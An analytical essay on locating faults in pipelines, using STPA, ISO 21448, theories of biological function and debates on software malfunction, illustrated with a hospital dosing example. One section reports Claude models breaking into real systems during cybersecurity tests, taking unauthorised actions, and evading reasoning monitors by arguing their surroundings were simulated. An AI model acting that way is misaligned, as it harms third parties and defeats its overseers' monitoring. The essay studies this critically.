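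Leveson's accident model, STAMP, treats safety as a problem of control. Controllers, which can be people, programs or organisations, have to keep a process within safe limits. Each acts on a model of the process, which feedback should keep up to date. If that model is wrong, a controller can issue a dangerous command while working as designed. The lander's stored value was "touchdown" when it was still 40 metres up, and MCAS was using a false angle of attack. Uber's software represented a woman crossing the road as a stationary object or a cyclist riding along the next lane.

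STPA, or System-Theoretic Process Analysis, turns this model into a way of finding hazards in advance. In the hospital example, it would go roughly like this:

1. **Define the losses and hazards.** The loss is an injured patient, and the hazard is a released dose that is far from the right one.
2. **Draw the control structure.** The analysts map who or what gives each command and what information comes back. The checker can release a dose or reject it, but it receives only the dose.
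3. **Find the unsafe commands.** For each command, they ask when it would be dangerous to give it, to omit it, to give it at the wrong time, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long. Releasing a dose is dangerous if the weight behind it is wrong. Rejecting a dose is dangerous if the patient needs it.
4. **Explain how each could happen.** The checker could release a dose based on a wrong weight because nothing tells it what the patient weighs.

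The analysts can find this gap without predicting why the weight will be wrong. The gap covers pounds read as kilograms, a misread digit and the previous patient's weight. Step 3 also shows the drawback of a strict fix. A 250 mg limit, for example, would deny heavier patients their proper dose.

STPA does not estimate how likely each scenario is, and its results depend on the people who carry it out. The lander case is also some evidence that older methods can identify this kind of accident. Before the landing, more than 50 senior experts had used a fault tree, a diagram that works backwards from an unwanted event to its possible causes. Leveson criticises such methods for concentrating on component failures, but JPL found that this fault tree had listed a premature touchdown signal. The experts dropped the matter because the contractor's description of the software and its testing reassured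 them. A better list of hazards would not have helped, because someone still had to compare that description with the code.

### ISO 21448 and hazards without malfunction

Car industry standards make a similar distinction. ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions in a vehicle's electronics or software, while ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, a subject it calls "safety of the intended functionality". These hazards can come from an insufficiency of specification, which means that the specified behaviour is incomplete or unsafe in some situation, or from a performance insufficiency, which means that the technology isn't capable enough, as when a camera can't make out an object in glare. Either shortcoming causes harm only when a triggering condition occurs on the road.

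In the Tempe crash, the missing goal for pedestrians who cross away from crosswalks was an insufficiency of specification, and the unstable classification was a performance insufficiency. The triggering condition was a person pushing a bicycle across the road at night. The standard also covers foreseeable misuse, such as drivers no longer paying attention to an automated system.

The three dosing cases fit the scheme, although the standards apply only to road vehicles. Case 1 is an insufficiency of specification, case 2 is a performance insufficiency, and case 3 belongs under ISO 26262.

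Manufacturers following ISO 21448 reduce the risk from known hazardous scenarios and search for unknown ones. The first version of the standard, a preliminary one, appeared in 2019, after the Tempe crash. But the crash scenario was already known. Operators told NTSB that they routinely met jaywalking pedestrians, and Uber trained them for such encounters on a closed course with motorised dummies. Uber's prediction software still did not properly handle jaywalking pedestrians.

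### Was some part always defective?

One objection is that this category depends on where investigators stop looking. Avižienis and colleagues class a bad requirement as a fault, so "no component failed" may only mean that the defect was in the requirements.

The objection is right about the lander. Anyone who compared the system requirements with the software specification could have found the missing sentence without knowing that a spacecraft would crash. Leveson is unlikely to disagree, since flawed requirements are central to Leveson's account of software-related accidents. The dispute here is mostly about whether to call a flawed requirement a component failure, which is related to whether design errors count as malfunctions.

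The fault in the Tempe crash is harder to locate. Uber's prediction software discarded an object's past positions whenever the perception software reclassified it. Uber could have reduced the harm either by keeping the positions or by making the classifications stable, and with stable classifications the rule would have done little harm. Calling the rule the defect assumes that the prediction software should have adapted to the perception software, and we can't determine that from either module alone. If we instead call the combination defective, we accept Leveson's point that components can cause an accident through their interaction even when each meets its requirements.

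The objection fails for some tolerated errors. Suppose the hospital buys the best form reader available, adds an independent second reading, and accepts one wrong weight in a million. A patient may still eventually get an overdose. The hospital could not have demanded perfection, because no supplier can provide it. If the overdose alone proves that the requirement was bad, then so does every accident, and the objection cannot distinguish bad requirements from good ones. A critic has to show what was wrong with the requirement given what the people who wrote it could have known. That is easy if the requirement allowed a 1% error rate with no second reading, but much harder if it allowed only one error in a million.

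Testing software against its specification can't reveal that the specification is wrong. The lander's software passed such tests, and more of them would not have prevented the loss of the lander.

### When a module has reason to doubt its input

The calculator isn't at fault for accepting a weight of 150 kg, because it has no other information, but more capable modules often do. In 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions described a fictional scenario and said the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in an outside partner's test environment had connected them to the internet.

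In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* described the first three incidents. At the time, the company considered them closer to operational failures because the models repeatedly referred to their surroundings as a simulation. By Meyer's rule, this would be the caller's bug, because a false statement in the instructions violated the models' precondition.

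In September, after finding a fourth incident, Anthropic revised this view in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). It concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards treating the internet as simulated despite considerable evidence that it was real. It also judged the models reckless, meaning willing to cause harm in the narrow pursuit of a task.

Researchers showed the individual outputs from the incident, without the preceding context, to separate copies of Claude Mythos 5, the model whose behaviour worried Anthropic most. These copies were much more likely to recognise signs of a real system. That is suggestive, but the comparison isn't quite fair. The original model had been told it had no internet access, which was a legitimate reason to lean towards thinking it was in a simulation.

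The experiments that changed the evidence are more convincing. When researchers edited the record to make it clearer that the surroundings were real, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much the same, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the incident, it took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. All three had the same false premise, so it can't explain the difference. Anthropic cautions that results from a simulation may not carry over to the real world.

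A model should stop and ask whenever pH is greater than c, where p is the probability that its surroundings are real, H is the harm from continuing if they are, and c is the harm caused by the delay. If H is 1,000 times c, the model should stop whenever p is above one in 1,000. A model that was 95% sure it was in a simulation put p at 5% and should still have stopped, so the charge of recklessness can stand even if the models believed what they wrote.

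The same formula explains why a component shouldn't always doubt its inputs. Stopping can be dangerous too, since a lander that ignores a real touchdown may tip over, and a car that brakes for every false alarm is a hazard. A component also needs some evidence that separates good inputs from bad ones. The dosing calculator has none. The lander's software had some, because at 40 metres the sensor was correctly signalling no contact, but the software used that signal only to decide that the sensor was healthy. It could not weigh the signal against the touchdown it had stored, so its designers were responsible for comparing them.

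Claude shares that duty, because Anthropic built it to weigh evidence and expects it to "behave appropriately when other layers fail". Judged by that broader specification, the models fell short even though their instructions were false. Anthropic also believes that the incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. Both findings can be true, because which part departed from its specification is a separate question from which change would have prevented the harm.

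The false statement explains some incidents better than others. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise permitted the attack. None of the instructions specified which systems were in scope, so this incident also involved a gap like the one in case 1. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. This kind of behaviour evidently does not require a misconfiguration. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that, in a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions after the testers had deliberately given it internet access.

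Anthropic also tested whether its monitors would have caught the incidents. Its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour, but another set, which reviewed the models' written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's argument that nothing around it was real. Like the hospital's checker, these monitors relied on a conclusion from the module they were supposed to check.

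## Proper function, and parts that respond correctly to bad signals

The investigators of the Mars lander and the Tempe crash could compare each part with a written requirement. Nobody wrote a specification for the heart, yet doctors can tell a failing heart from a healthy one next to a blocked artery. Philosophers of biology have tried to explain the basis for such judgements. Their answers are useful for pipelines because a body, like a pipeline, consists of parts that act on each other's outputs, and one part can do exactly what it is for while the whole comes to harm.

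### Which effect has to fail

A part's proper function is what the part is for, whether or not it succeeds on a given occasion. In *Functions as Selected Effects* (1991), the philosopher Karen Neander defends the view that a trait's proper function is the effect for which natural selection favoured it. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only pumping helped our ancestors to survive and reproduce, so pumping is the heart's function. On this account, a heart that has stopped pumping is malfunctioning, because its function depends on its evolutionary history and is therefore still to pump.

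Selection favoured hearts for several linked effects. Hearts pumped, which circulated blood, which brought oxygen to the body's cells and so kept the animal alive. If a clot blocks an artery, the heart goes on pumping but the blood no longer circulates as it should. One of the heart's selected effects has failed, so the heart might seem to be malfunctioning.

Neander answers that it isn't. A part malfunctions only when it cannot produce its most proximal effect, the one it can produce "more or less on its own". The heart needs open arteries to circulate blood, and it also needs lungs to supply oxygen, but it can pump even if neither works perfectly. Neander also gives the example of a mammal that is infertile because her fallopian tubes are blocked. Her ovaries no longer help to produce offspring, but biologists do not say that they are malfunctioning.

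Neander still counted the more distant effects as functions. Fagerberg and Garson, in *Proper Functions are Proximal Functions*, argue that these effects are only benefits that normally follow when a part performs its function. Otherwise the heart, the liver and the lungs would all have the same function, keeping us alive. They add that when a car won't go, every part of the engine is failing to make it go, so a mechanic who looked for parts failing in that way might replace the crankshaft when a timer was at fault. They and Neander agree about which part is broken in the cases of the blocked artery and the blocked tubes.

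Many parts have a response function, which is to produce a certain output in response to a certain input. A uterus without a fetus isn't failing, because its function is to carry one after fertilisation. According to Fagerberg and Garson, a response function can fail in only two ways. Either the input arrives and the output does not follow, or the output occurs without the input. A toaster has failed if it stays cold when someone plugs it in and presses the lever, or if it heats up in its box in the attic.

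A misleading input is not on that list. Suppose someone hallucinates voices behind a door and comes to believe people are there. Fagerberg and Garson think the mechanism that forms beliefs is working as designed under poor conditions, since it produced the belief that best fitted what the person seemed to hear. They warn against presuming that a patient's delusions must come from a fault in this mechanism.

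### One broken module, several kinds of trouble

In *Darwin in the Madhouse*, the philosophers Murphy and Stich (2011) apply a similar idea to mental disorders. They start from evolutionary psychology's picture of the mind as a large collection of specialised modules, shaped by natural selection, many of which take other modules' outputs as input. When a module produces troublesome output, the problem may be in its own processing or its private store of information, or the module may be working properly but receiving bad input from upstream.

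Murphy and Stich complain that psychiatry's standard manual, the DSM, hides this difference because it sorts disorders by their symptoms. They compare this to classifying broken television sets by what the viewer notices, without knowing how a television works. Such a scheme would group faults that need different repairs and separate identical faults that look different on the screen.

A broken module that feeds several others can produce several very different groups of symptoms. Murphy and Stich suggest that this may partly explain why mental disorders cluster in the same people. In one national survey, more than half of all lifetime disorders occurred in the 14% of people who had had at least three. Murphy and Stich accept that damage to a general-purpose system could have the same result. In the hospital, if the form reader also supplied weights to other departments, the single bug in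 case 3 could lead three departments to report different problems: an overdose in the pharmacy, a wrong calorie target in the kitchen and an unsuitable mattress on the ward.

The same symptoms can come from one broken module or two. Repairing the upstream module is enough if it is the only one broken, but if the downstream module is broken as well, it will still produce bad output when its input is right. Murphy and Stich therefore want a diagnosis to list every module in the chain that is producing bad output and state whether each is broken or merely receiving bad input.

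The Capgras delusion, in which a patient believes that an exact double has replaced their spouse, may be an example of both. On the explanation Murphy and Stich discuss, fully recognizing a face requires a visual match and an emotional response, and these patients lack the emotional response. The recognition system works as designed but receives only half of its input. But most people who had this experience would suspect that something was wrong with themselves, so the system that forms beliefs is probably malfunctioning too.

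Murphy and Stich have a separate category for modules that work as natural selection shaped them to, but in surroundings that have changed. A strong fear of heights may have been useful to hunter-gatherers, but it can keep a city dweller out of aeroplanes and glass lifts. They argue that nothing in the mind is malfunctioning in such cases.

Murphy and Stich describe the psychological theories behind their examples as speculative, and the philosopher Sally Ferguson doubts that their scheme can guide diagnosis. One example is dysthymia, a depressed mood that lasts for years. Murphy and Stich suggest that some patients have a broken module for keeping track of favours, while others have a sound module but have never learned what their culture thinks a favour is worth. Ferguson objects that Murphy and Stich give no reason to trace this second problem to a faulty upstream module. She also doubts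 that our ancestors' surroundings were stable enough for natural selection to have shaped all these modules, because people migrated and altered the places where they lived.

These objections weaken the application to psychiatry more than the distinction itself. Engineers can take out a calculator and feed it correct information, but nobody can do that with a patient's reciprocity module.

### Fuel failure and signal failure

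*A Domino Theory of Disease* (Fagerberg, 2024) distinguishes two ways a part can depend on its surroundings. In a fuel failure, a part cannot perform its proximal function because something it needs is missing. In a signal failure, a part performs its response function, but the input is abnormal, so the response no longer brings its usual benefits. The cause can be the outside world or another part of the same body. If it is another part, Fagerberg's definitions require that part to be dysfunctional, meaning it fails to perform its own proximal function.

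| | Cause in the outside world | Cause in another, dysfunctional part |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel failure | Lungs with no breathable air | A brain short of oxygen because a faulty heart beats too slowly |
| Signal failure | A gosling that imprints on a fox | A healthy heart that beats too slowly because of an overactive vagus nerve |

A newly hatched gosling becomes attached to the first large, suitably moving thing it sees, which is nearly always its mother. If the gosling attaches to a fox instead, its imprinting mechanism has still worked properly. Similarly, the vagus nerve helps regulate the heart rate, and part of the heart's function is to respond to it. A heart that slows down because the nerve is overactive is therefore working properly, however bad the result, and replacing the heart would not remove the cause.

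The philosopher Jerome Wakefield disagrees about the gosling, which in his version imprints on a porcupine and would go on following porcupines even if someone put it back beside its mother. He takes this as evidence that something in the gosling is dysfunctional. Fagerberg and Garson ask which part that could be. The imprinting mechanism would have chosen the mother if she had been there, and the stored image is guiding the gosling towards porcupines, as an image produced in this way arguably should. They also suspect that the danger of following a porcupine distorts our judgement, since a gosling that imprinted on a kind human might live longer than usual.

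That is a good defence of the imprinting mechanism, though Fagerberg and Garson admit they have no settled view on the function of the stored image. Wakefield is right that a bad signal can leave something behind that keeps causing harm after the signal has gone. Whatever we call it, the Mars lander's stored "touchdown" caused harm in this way.

### Lasting damage, spare parts and compensation

Sometimes a bad signal or missing fuel clearly breaks a part. When a fish is out of water, its brain stops working properly for lack of oxygen, and if it stays out too long, the brain tissue suffers damage that returning it to water cannot undo. A hormone signal can also cause damage. An overactive thyroid gland releases too much hormone, which makes the heart beat fast and irregularly and over time can lead to heart failure. The patient then has two disorders, and treating the thyroid may not cure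 the heart. Fagerberg calls the heart failure a secondary dysfunction, because an earlier dysfunction in the same body caused it.

Something similar could happen to the hospital's checker if staff regularly reset its limit to fit recent doses. After months of doses based on wrong weights, the limit itself could be wrong, and fixing the form reader would not correct it.

Fagerberg's main purpose is to define disease. Everyone has some dead cells, which cannot perform their function, but nobody would call a person ill because of one dead cell. Fagerberg proposes that diseases are domino dysfunctions, which cause other parts to become dysfunctional or to suffer fuel or signal failures. Dysfunctions with little or no effect on other parts are trivial, and they differ from diseases only in degree.

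A dysfunction can be trivial because few other parts rely on the one that failed, as with a peacock's tail. It can also be trivial because the body has a spare, such as a second kidney, or because other parts compensate. Fagerberg describes U.D., a boy who had his right occipital lobe and part of his temporal lobe removed at age six to treat epilepsy. These regions help people recognise faces. Before he was eleven he could recognise faces normally, and scans indicated that regions in the left half of his brain had taken over the work. The missing regions had not regained their function, but their loss no longer impaired the parts that had depended on them.

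Compensation makes a fault harmless but also hard to find. Suppose the hospital had a second form reader and used it whenever the first one failed to read a weight. The bug in case 3 would harm nobody, and anyone who looked for faults by working backwards from overdoses would miss it. The hospital would still have lost its spare, like a healthy person who has lost a kidney. Fagerberg classes that loss as a risk factor for disease.

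### The dosing cases

Neander and Fagerberg developed these ideas for living things, so applying them to the hospital pipeline is an inference that substitutes a designer's purpose for natural selection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* notes that philosophers in the field usually allow selection by "some other similar process" to fix a function. Whether writing or training a program is similar enough is a separate question.

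Case 3 fits signal failure between parts. The form reader was dysfunctional because it returned the previous patient's weight, 150 kg. The calculator performed its proximal function, which is to double the number it receives, and the resulting dose harmed the patient.

The checker fits Fagerberg's definition of signal failure less neatly, because the definition mentions only input from a dysfunctional part, and the checker's input came from the calculator, which was working. It seems reasonable to extend the definition to bad signals that reach a part through working ones. Otherwise a long pipeline whose only broken module is the first would contain only one case of signal failure, however many modules then acted on the wrong number.

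In Case 1, no part upstream of the calculator is dysfunctional, because the form reader returned "154" as its specification required. As before, the calculator receives a wrong number and doubles it. But the case is closer to that of the gosling, or the city dweller with a fear of heights, where a part works but is in surroundings it was not made for. The calculator was made to receive weights in kilograms. Ferguson's doubts about ancestral surroundings matter less here because the calculator's contract specifies the conditions it can rely on. They would matter for a module whose designers never wrote those conditions down.

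The comparison also has a limit. Geese normally hatch beside their mothers, so we know what a normal start looks like. If this hospital has always used forms in pounds, the modules have been mismatched since they were connected, and we have no period of normal operation to compare with the present.

Case 2 depends on what the form reader's function is. If its function is to return the number on the form, it failed when it returned 170 for 70. Fagerberg defines dysfunction as "the failure or inability" to perform the most proximal function, so a single error seems to count as dysfunction, and case 2 would then be a signal failure like case 3.

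But suppose the form reader's function is to return the digits that best fit the marks on the paper, and a stray pen stroke in front of the 70 looks like a 1. Then the form reader, like the gosling, has performed its function. Neander's test supports this description, because a form reader can match marks to digits more or less on its own but cannot ensure that the marks are clear. If the 70 was clear, the form reader failed under either description.

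A single error may not make a part dysfunctional. Some philosophers would count a part as dysfunctional only if it is less reliable than the organs that selection favoured, which were never perfectly reliable. By the same reasoning, a form reader that stays within its 1% error rate is not dysfunctional, even when it wrongly returns 170. *Biological Mistake Theory and the Question of Function* argues that the mistakes organisms make are a distinct phenomenon, not just a kind of malfunction. On that view, a form reader with nothing wrong with it could still make a mistake by returning 170.

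### How the description changes the verdict

The form reader is not the only module whose verdict changes with the description of its function.

| Part and supposed function | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator: double any number it receives | Works | Works | Works |
| Calculator: give a dose only in response to the patient's true weight in kilograms | Malfunctions | Malfunctions | Malfunctions |
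| Form reader: return the number on the form | Works | Malfunctions | Malfunctions |
| Form reader: return the digits that best fit the marks | Works | Depends on the marks | Malfunctions |
| Whole pipeline: prescribe 2 mg per kilogram of the patient's weight | Malfunctions | Malfunctions | Malfunctions |

The second row applies the toaster rule. If the calculator is supposed to respond only to a true weight in kilograms, then any dose it gives in response to something else is an output without the proper input, like heat from a toaster in a box. A contract leads to the opposite conclusion, because under Meyer's rule a routine is not required to do anything for its caller when its precondition is false. So the calculator is at fault if "the patient's weight in kilograms" is the trigger of a response function, but not if it is an assumption in a contract.

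Neander's test favors the description in the first row. The calculator can double a number on its own, but a bare "154" doesn't give it enough information to distinguish pounds from kilograms, or one patient from another. If we chose the second row, we would have to count the calculator as malfunctioning whenever anything upstream went wrong, and we could no longer distinguish a broken part from a part with bad input.

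The test does not settle every case. In earlier work, Garson held that an unplugged toaster fails to perform its function although it isn't dysfunctional. Fagerberg and Garson now say that it is performing its function, because a toaster is supposed to heat only when it has electricity. But one could equally say that lungs are supposed to enable breathing only when there is air, so lungs in an airless place would be working too, whereas Fagerberg treats them as a case of fuel failure. Fagerberg and Garson concede that response functions make it much harder to determine whether a system is working correctly. They regard this as a strength of their theory, but it is a drawback for anyone who has to assign blame for an overdose.

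Where we locate a fault also depends on how finely we divide a system into parts. The form reader in case 3 seems plainly broken when treated as one module, but it has parts of its own. Suppose its parser correctly reports that it cannot read the weight field, its memory keeps the last weight until a new one arrives, and its output routine returns whatever is in memory. Each part does what its author intended, and the missing line of code that should have cleared the memory belongs to none of them. Inside the form reader, case 3 then looks like case 1, a gap between working parts.

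This is consistent if functions are nested, as Fagerberg and Garson treat them. The heart has one function and its valves have others, and a whole can fail at something that is not the function of any single part. They also connect functions with repair, which suggests where to stop dividing a system into parts. The hospital can replace the form reader but cannot edit its code, so for the hospital the form reader is broken. The supplier's programmers can edit the code, so they need the finer description to know what to add.

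### Other theories of function

All of these verdicts assume that a part's history, or its designer's purpose, fixes its function. Robert Cummins proposed instead that a part's function is its contribution to some capacity of the whole that an investigator wants to explain. An investigator explaining how the hospital prevents overdoses might say that the checker's function is to stop them, which it fails to do in all three cases. If the question were how drugs reach patients, the checker's function might instead be to release doses, which it does successfully. Fagerberg and Garson object that if our interests decide between functions like these, there may be no fact about whether a part is malfunctioning.

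On organisational accounts, a part's function is its contribution to maintaining a system that in turn maintains the part. A heart has a function because it helps to sustain the body that sustains it. The dosing pipeline does not repair or rebuild its own modules, so the relevant system would have to include the hospital's staff and perhaps its suppliers. Fagerberg avoids relying on these accounts because they may be too broad. Some diseases also sustain themselves, and nobody wants to attribute functions to those.

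Christopher Boorse's theory is statistical. Roughly, a part's function is what parts of its kind typically contribute to survival and reproduction, and a part is dysfunctional when it contributes much less than is typical. *Biostatistical Theory Versus Harmful Dysfunction* compares this theory with Wakefield's. It concludes that the two define function differently but classify enough cases alike that the difference can usually be ignored in practice.

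That agreement may not carry over to software. A bad heart stands out because hearts vary, but copies of a program are identical. If the form reader's supplier sold the same version to 500 hospitals, all 500 copies would lack the line that clears the old weight, and the form reader in case 3 would be typical among them. To call it broken, someone would have to compare it with form readers of other makes or with what its designers meant it to do.

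## Whether software and trained models can malfunction

Because all copies of a program share the same bugs, no copy stands out as broken the way a bad heart does among healthy ones. Floridi, Fresco and Primiero (2015), in *On malfunctioning software*, go further and conclude that a copy of a program cannot malfunction. If they are right, no program in a pipeline malfunctions, even in case 3, where the form reader has a bug.

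### Dysfunction and misfunction

Floridi and colleagues distinguish a type, such as a model of car, from its tokens, the individual cars. A token dysfunctions if it performs its function less reliably or less effectively than people can justifiably expect of its type. A starter motor with a few missing teeth usually starts the car but fails more often than a normal one. A cracked wiper works every time but leaves streaks. A cheap dart gun that often misses is not dysfunctional if other guns of the same type miss as often. A missile in perfect order can also miss its target.

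An object misfunctions if it does its job but also has an avoidable harmful side effect. One film camera, for example, took good pictures but overheated and could burn the photographer. Floridi and colleagues reject defining a camera's function as taking pictures without burning anybody, which would make the overheating a dysfunction too. They argue that such a definition would have to exclude every possible harm, and the list would never end.

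To count as a misfunction, the harm must also be avoidable. An oven misfunctions if it scorches the floor because it has no heat shield, since other ovens cook without doing so. Polluting petrol cars do not misfunction as long as drivers have no comparable alternative, but Floridi and colleagues expect that judgement to change as clean cars become widely available.

A whole type can misfunction, as the oven did. But if every pen of a model writes badly, each writes as well as anyone can expect of that model, so Floridi and colleagues would blame the design rather than call the individual pens dysfunctional.

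### Why a copy of a program cannot dysfunction

In software, the type is the compiled program and the tokens are its installed copies. If a programmer means to multiply x by y but enters a plus sign, every copy adds. No copy is less reliable than the others, so no copy dysfunctions, and the error is in the design. If a damaged disk corrupts one copy, the hardware has failed. If a compiler, which translates code into machine instructions, mistranslates correct code, the fault is in the compiler, which is itself a program with a design.

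Copies cannot misfunction either, because every normal copy has the same side effect. A software type can misfunction, but only in comparison with another type. Suppose a version of Microsoft Word restarts whenever someone switches to a right-to-left language and indents the text, while a rival word processor does not. Word then misfunctions as a word processor, though Floridi and colleagues trace even this to a design error. If Word were the only word processor, they would compare it with a possible program that met the same requirements without restarting.

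This last move weakens their case. If we can judge a program against one that is merely possible, we can also judge the program that adds against a possible one that multiplies, and call the first dysfunctional. Floridi and colleagues allow a similar comparison for cameras, where a model that never took a picture would count as dysfunctional compared with cameras in general. So their conclusion holds only if we compare a program solely with its own copies.

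### What follows for a pipeline

On this view, if every program in a pipeline runs as written on working hardware, no module has malfunctioned, even if the resulting dose is wrong. Case 3 is then a design error, like case 1.

The two cases still differ in where the design went wrong. *Bias and Miscomputation* (Manganini, 2025) sets out five levels at which people can describe a program: its intended function, the operations needed to fulfil it, the algorithm, the code and the physical execution. In case 3, the form reader's code does not do what its specification requires. In case 1, all the code meets its specifications, but the specifications together do not produce the 2 mg per kilogram that the hospital intended. An investigator who accepts Floridi and colleagues' argument can still ask at which level two descriptions stopped matching, and who wrote them.

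### The EVE Online bug

One of Floridi and colleagues' examples is an update to the online game *EVE Online* that left some computers unable to start. Thorsteinsson (2007) gives the developer's account in *About the boot.ini issue*. The game had a file called boot.ini, which is also the name of a Windows startup file. The installer for the update set the game's folder as its destination and then ran a command to delete "boot.ini" without giving the full path. The developers assumed the command would act in the game's folder, but it acted in the top folder of the drive and deleted the Windows file.

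Floridi and colleagues treat this as a design error because every copy of the update contained it. But identical copies had different effects. Windows could recover if it was installed on the first partition of the startup drive, as it was on most of the company's own computers. Thorsteinsson installed the update on the evening of the release, restarted and noticed nothing wrong.

de Haas and Houkes (2025), in *Can’t Software Malfunction?*, argue that the case against software malfunction rests on two false presuppositions. One is complete control, the idea that engineers fully determine a machine's behaviour through the software they write. De Haas and Houkes object that software has become too complex for any technique to find every fault reliably. The other is self-containedness, the idea that a program is a complete unit that fixes what the machine will do. They object that many people's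 activities now shape how software is made and run, so its performance can vary without any hardware failure or design error. In a summary on the website Understanding Software (2025), they add that questions about what failed, why, and who could have foreseen it generally have no single clear answer.

The objection that engineers lack complete control over software is a better reason to excuse them for its faults than to conclude that software malfunctions. A fault that nobody could have found is still a fault in the design, even if nobody deserves blame for it.

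The objection to self-containedness is stronger. Suppose two hospitals install identical copies of the dosing pipeline on sound hardware, but one uses forms in kilograms and the other uses forms in pounds. The first copy gives the right doses and the second gives overdoses. If we call the choice of forms a design error because "design" covers everything that anyone does around the software, then every failure without a hardware cause is a design error by definition.

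In *A Philosophical Framework for Data-Driven Miscomputations* (2025), Buda, Manganini and Primiero (who also co-wrote the 2015 paper) agree that engineers lack complete control, but argue that de Haas and Houkes only move some of the responsibility to other engineers. In the *EVE Online* case, they say, the blame falls on the Windows engineers who let a program delete a startup file. Thorsteinsson wondered about this too but refused to blame Microsoft, reasoning that because Windows did not protect the file, other developers had to take care not to touch it. Buda and colleagues' argument works for this bug, where everyone who might be blamed is a software engineer. It works less well for the two hospitals, where the person who chose the forms may never have seen the software.

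### Who sets the standard

Buda and colleagues propose that a system is correct when the demands of everyone involved agree, including designers, programmers, owners and users. Manganini illustrates this with an example in which a hardware glitch keeps a pair of traffic lights red at the same time for a few extra seconds, and pedestrians start to cross during the pause. The designer considers the pause a fault, although the pedestrians think the lights are working well, and may eventually write it into the specification. De Haas has since taken a view closer to the designer's, arguing in a 2026 paper listed on PhilPeople that a program's function should reflect the effect its designer intended.

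For ordinary software, Buda and colleagues count an unforeseen use as a miscomputation only if the specification explicitly forbids it. This allows harmless inventions, such as the retired man who made paintings in Excel, but it is a poor rule for safety because the most dangerous uses are often those that nobody thought to forbid. The calculator's contract allows it to assume kilograms but has no rule about pounds, so on a strict reading, case 1 would not be a miscomputation until someone added a ban.

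Dewhurst (2020), in *There Is No Such Thing As Miscomputation*, argues that physical devices never miscompute, meaning that they never carry out a computation incorrectly. Take an AND gate, a circuit that gives a high voltage only if both its inputs are high. If its threshold drifts, it may give a high voltage when either input is high, which makes it an OR gate. Dewhurst agrees that the component has malfunctioned physically but denies that it has miscomputed. On his view, a device's physical structure determines the rule it computes, so the altered gate now computes OR correctly.

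Dewhurst classes everything else that goes wrong as design error, broadly defined to include mistakes by manufacturers and users. The calculator in the dosing cases is an example of what programmers call "garbage in, garbage out". Both Dewhurst's account and the idea of signal failure imply that the calculator responds properly to a bad input.

If a device's rule is whatever its structure makes it do, no device can break its rule, so Dewhurst's conclusion follows from the definition. The philosopher Tucker compares what a device does with what it was selected or designed to do, and calls a mismatch a miscomputation. Dewhurst accepts that such mismatches explain what people usually call miscomputation, so the dispute is mostly about the word. Dewhurst's practical reason for avoiding the word is that a programming error, a manufacturing defect and a worn component need different repairs.

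### Trained models and missing specifications

Every program discussed so far has had a written design, but nobody wrote the rules the form reader uses to turn marks on paper into digits. *Feature Interactions on Steroids* (2021) contrasts a trained captioning system with a program that computes taxes. A tax return is either right or wrong. Even if nobody has written down what each part of the tax program must do, someone could in principle do so if asked, and people can use that understanding to decide which part is to blame. The parts of the captioning system have no such clear specifications.

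Petricek (2017) presents the problem as a dialogue in *Miscomputation in software*. One speaker suggests that Google Translate followed the specification of its learning algorithm when it produced a bad translation. Another replies that the real specification must have been to translate accurately, but a speaker objects that this is more of a marketing slogan. A speaker then proposes that the training data need a specification too.

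Buda and colleagues argue that a learned model has no functional specification of its own. People decide what ordinary software should do before they write the code. A model's function emerges from training on data, so any specification it has is a product of that process. Buda and colleagues therefore treat the model as part of a system that also includes the training sample and the training engine, the program that fits the model to the sample.

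The form reader is only an apparent counterexample, because its contract specifies what the hospital requires but not how to read a smudged seven. No engineer can compare the model line by line with a rule for reading one. When the form reader returns 170 for 70, it breaks no rule that anyone wrote for that form.

Trained models may also weaken the premise that all copies perform alike. Copies that keep learning after installation can come to behave differently, and one may become less reliable than the rest, which would be a dysfunction by Floridi and colleagues' own definition. Randomness in a model's output doesn't weaken the premise, because every copy has the same chances of a good or bad answer.

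Some philosophers think that training resembles natural selection closely enough to give functions to the parts of a model. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) argues that functions come from deployment instead. A chatbot deployed to answer factual questions has that function, even if its developers trained it only to predict the next word. A part's function is whatever it does to help the system do its job, whether or not any engineer knows about it. Roman concrete survives in seawater because some of its minerals form structures that resist fracture. The Romans didn't know this, but on this account forming those structures was still the minerals' function.

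This theory allows trained models and their parts to malfunction. But in case 1, the form reader helps the hospital give the right dose by supplying weights in kilograms, and "154" doesn't do that. The form reader could then count as malfunctioning even though it met its specification, and a hospital could make an unchanged module malfunction just by ordering different forms.

Some reports on AI risk use "malfunction" even more broadly. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of Apollo Research, count misalignment (roughly, a model's pursuit of goals its developers did not intend) as a malfunction and call all other malfunctions "pure malfunctions".

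### Errors of design, prediction and justification

Buda and colleagues distinguish three kinds of error in trained systems. An error of design lies in the training sample or the training engine, which may be inconsistent or incomplete. For example, if engineers forget to set the batch size (the number of examples the model processes before each adjustment), the software may use an unsuitable default. A training sample without any handwritten sevens would be an error of design in the form reader.

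An error of prediction is a difference between the model's output and the truth. Let X be the input and Y the true answer. Buda and colleagues write Y = F(X) + ε, where F is the function that the model should learn and ε is the effect of everything the input does not reveal. The model learns only an approximation, F̂, so its error has two parts:

Y − F̂(X) = [F(X) − F̂(X)] + ε

For the form reader, X is the scan and Y is the patient's weight as the nurse meant to write it. Better training can shrink the part in brackets but not ε. If a stray pen stroke makes 70 look exactly like 170, no amount of training will let the form reader determine which number the nurse meant.

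Buda and colleagues also support the claim that prediction errors are inevitable with the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which all classification algorithms do equally well when averaged over all possible datasets. But the claim rests mainly on ε, because a hospital's forms are only one kind of data and the theorem doesn't rule out a model that reads them all correctly.

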